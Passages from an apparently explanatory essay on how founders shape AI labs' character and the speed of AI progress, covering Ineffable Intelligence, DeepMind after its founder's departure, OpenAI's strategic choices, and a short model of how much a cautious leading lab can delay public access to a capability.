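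Founders can also influence labs they never ran. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver started after leaving DeepMind. It aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and four of its six new co-founders are Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Hassabis had built DeepMind around reinforcement learning and hired many of the people who now continue that work. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first large round, whereas DeepMind's first large investor had put in $2.3 million. With that much money available, a well-known researcher can now pursue an unusual approach without first persuading a big company.

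A lab that lost its founder but kept its staff would show more clearly how much the founder had shaped it. DeepMind after August 2026 comes close, but some of its best-known researchers left at about the same time, and Google may have tightened its control of the lab. If DeepMind's scientific work now shrinks, any of these three changes could be the reason.

### How character changes speed

The choices that shape a lab's character can also affect how fast AI develops. OpenAI restructured in 2019, which let it raise the money for GPT-3. Its openness about the method helped others copy the model, and Altman's fear of Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. These choices therefore account for some of the months and years in earlier estimates of founders' effect on timing.

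Caution usually has less effect on the field's speed than boldness does, because rivals keep working while a cautious lab waits. Suppose the leading lab holds back a finished model, and its nearest rival is some months behind and releases as soon as it can:

Delay for the public = the time the leader waits or the runner-up lag, whichever is shorter

If the rival is three months behind, a two-month wait by the leader delays public access by two months, but a one-year wait delays it by only three. With gaps as short as those of 2026, no founder acting alone could have delayed the public arrival of a given ability by more than a few months. The delay could be somewhat longer if the leader also kept its results secret, since the rival would then have to find out for itself that the method works. This limit does not apply if the rival also agrees to wait.
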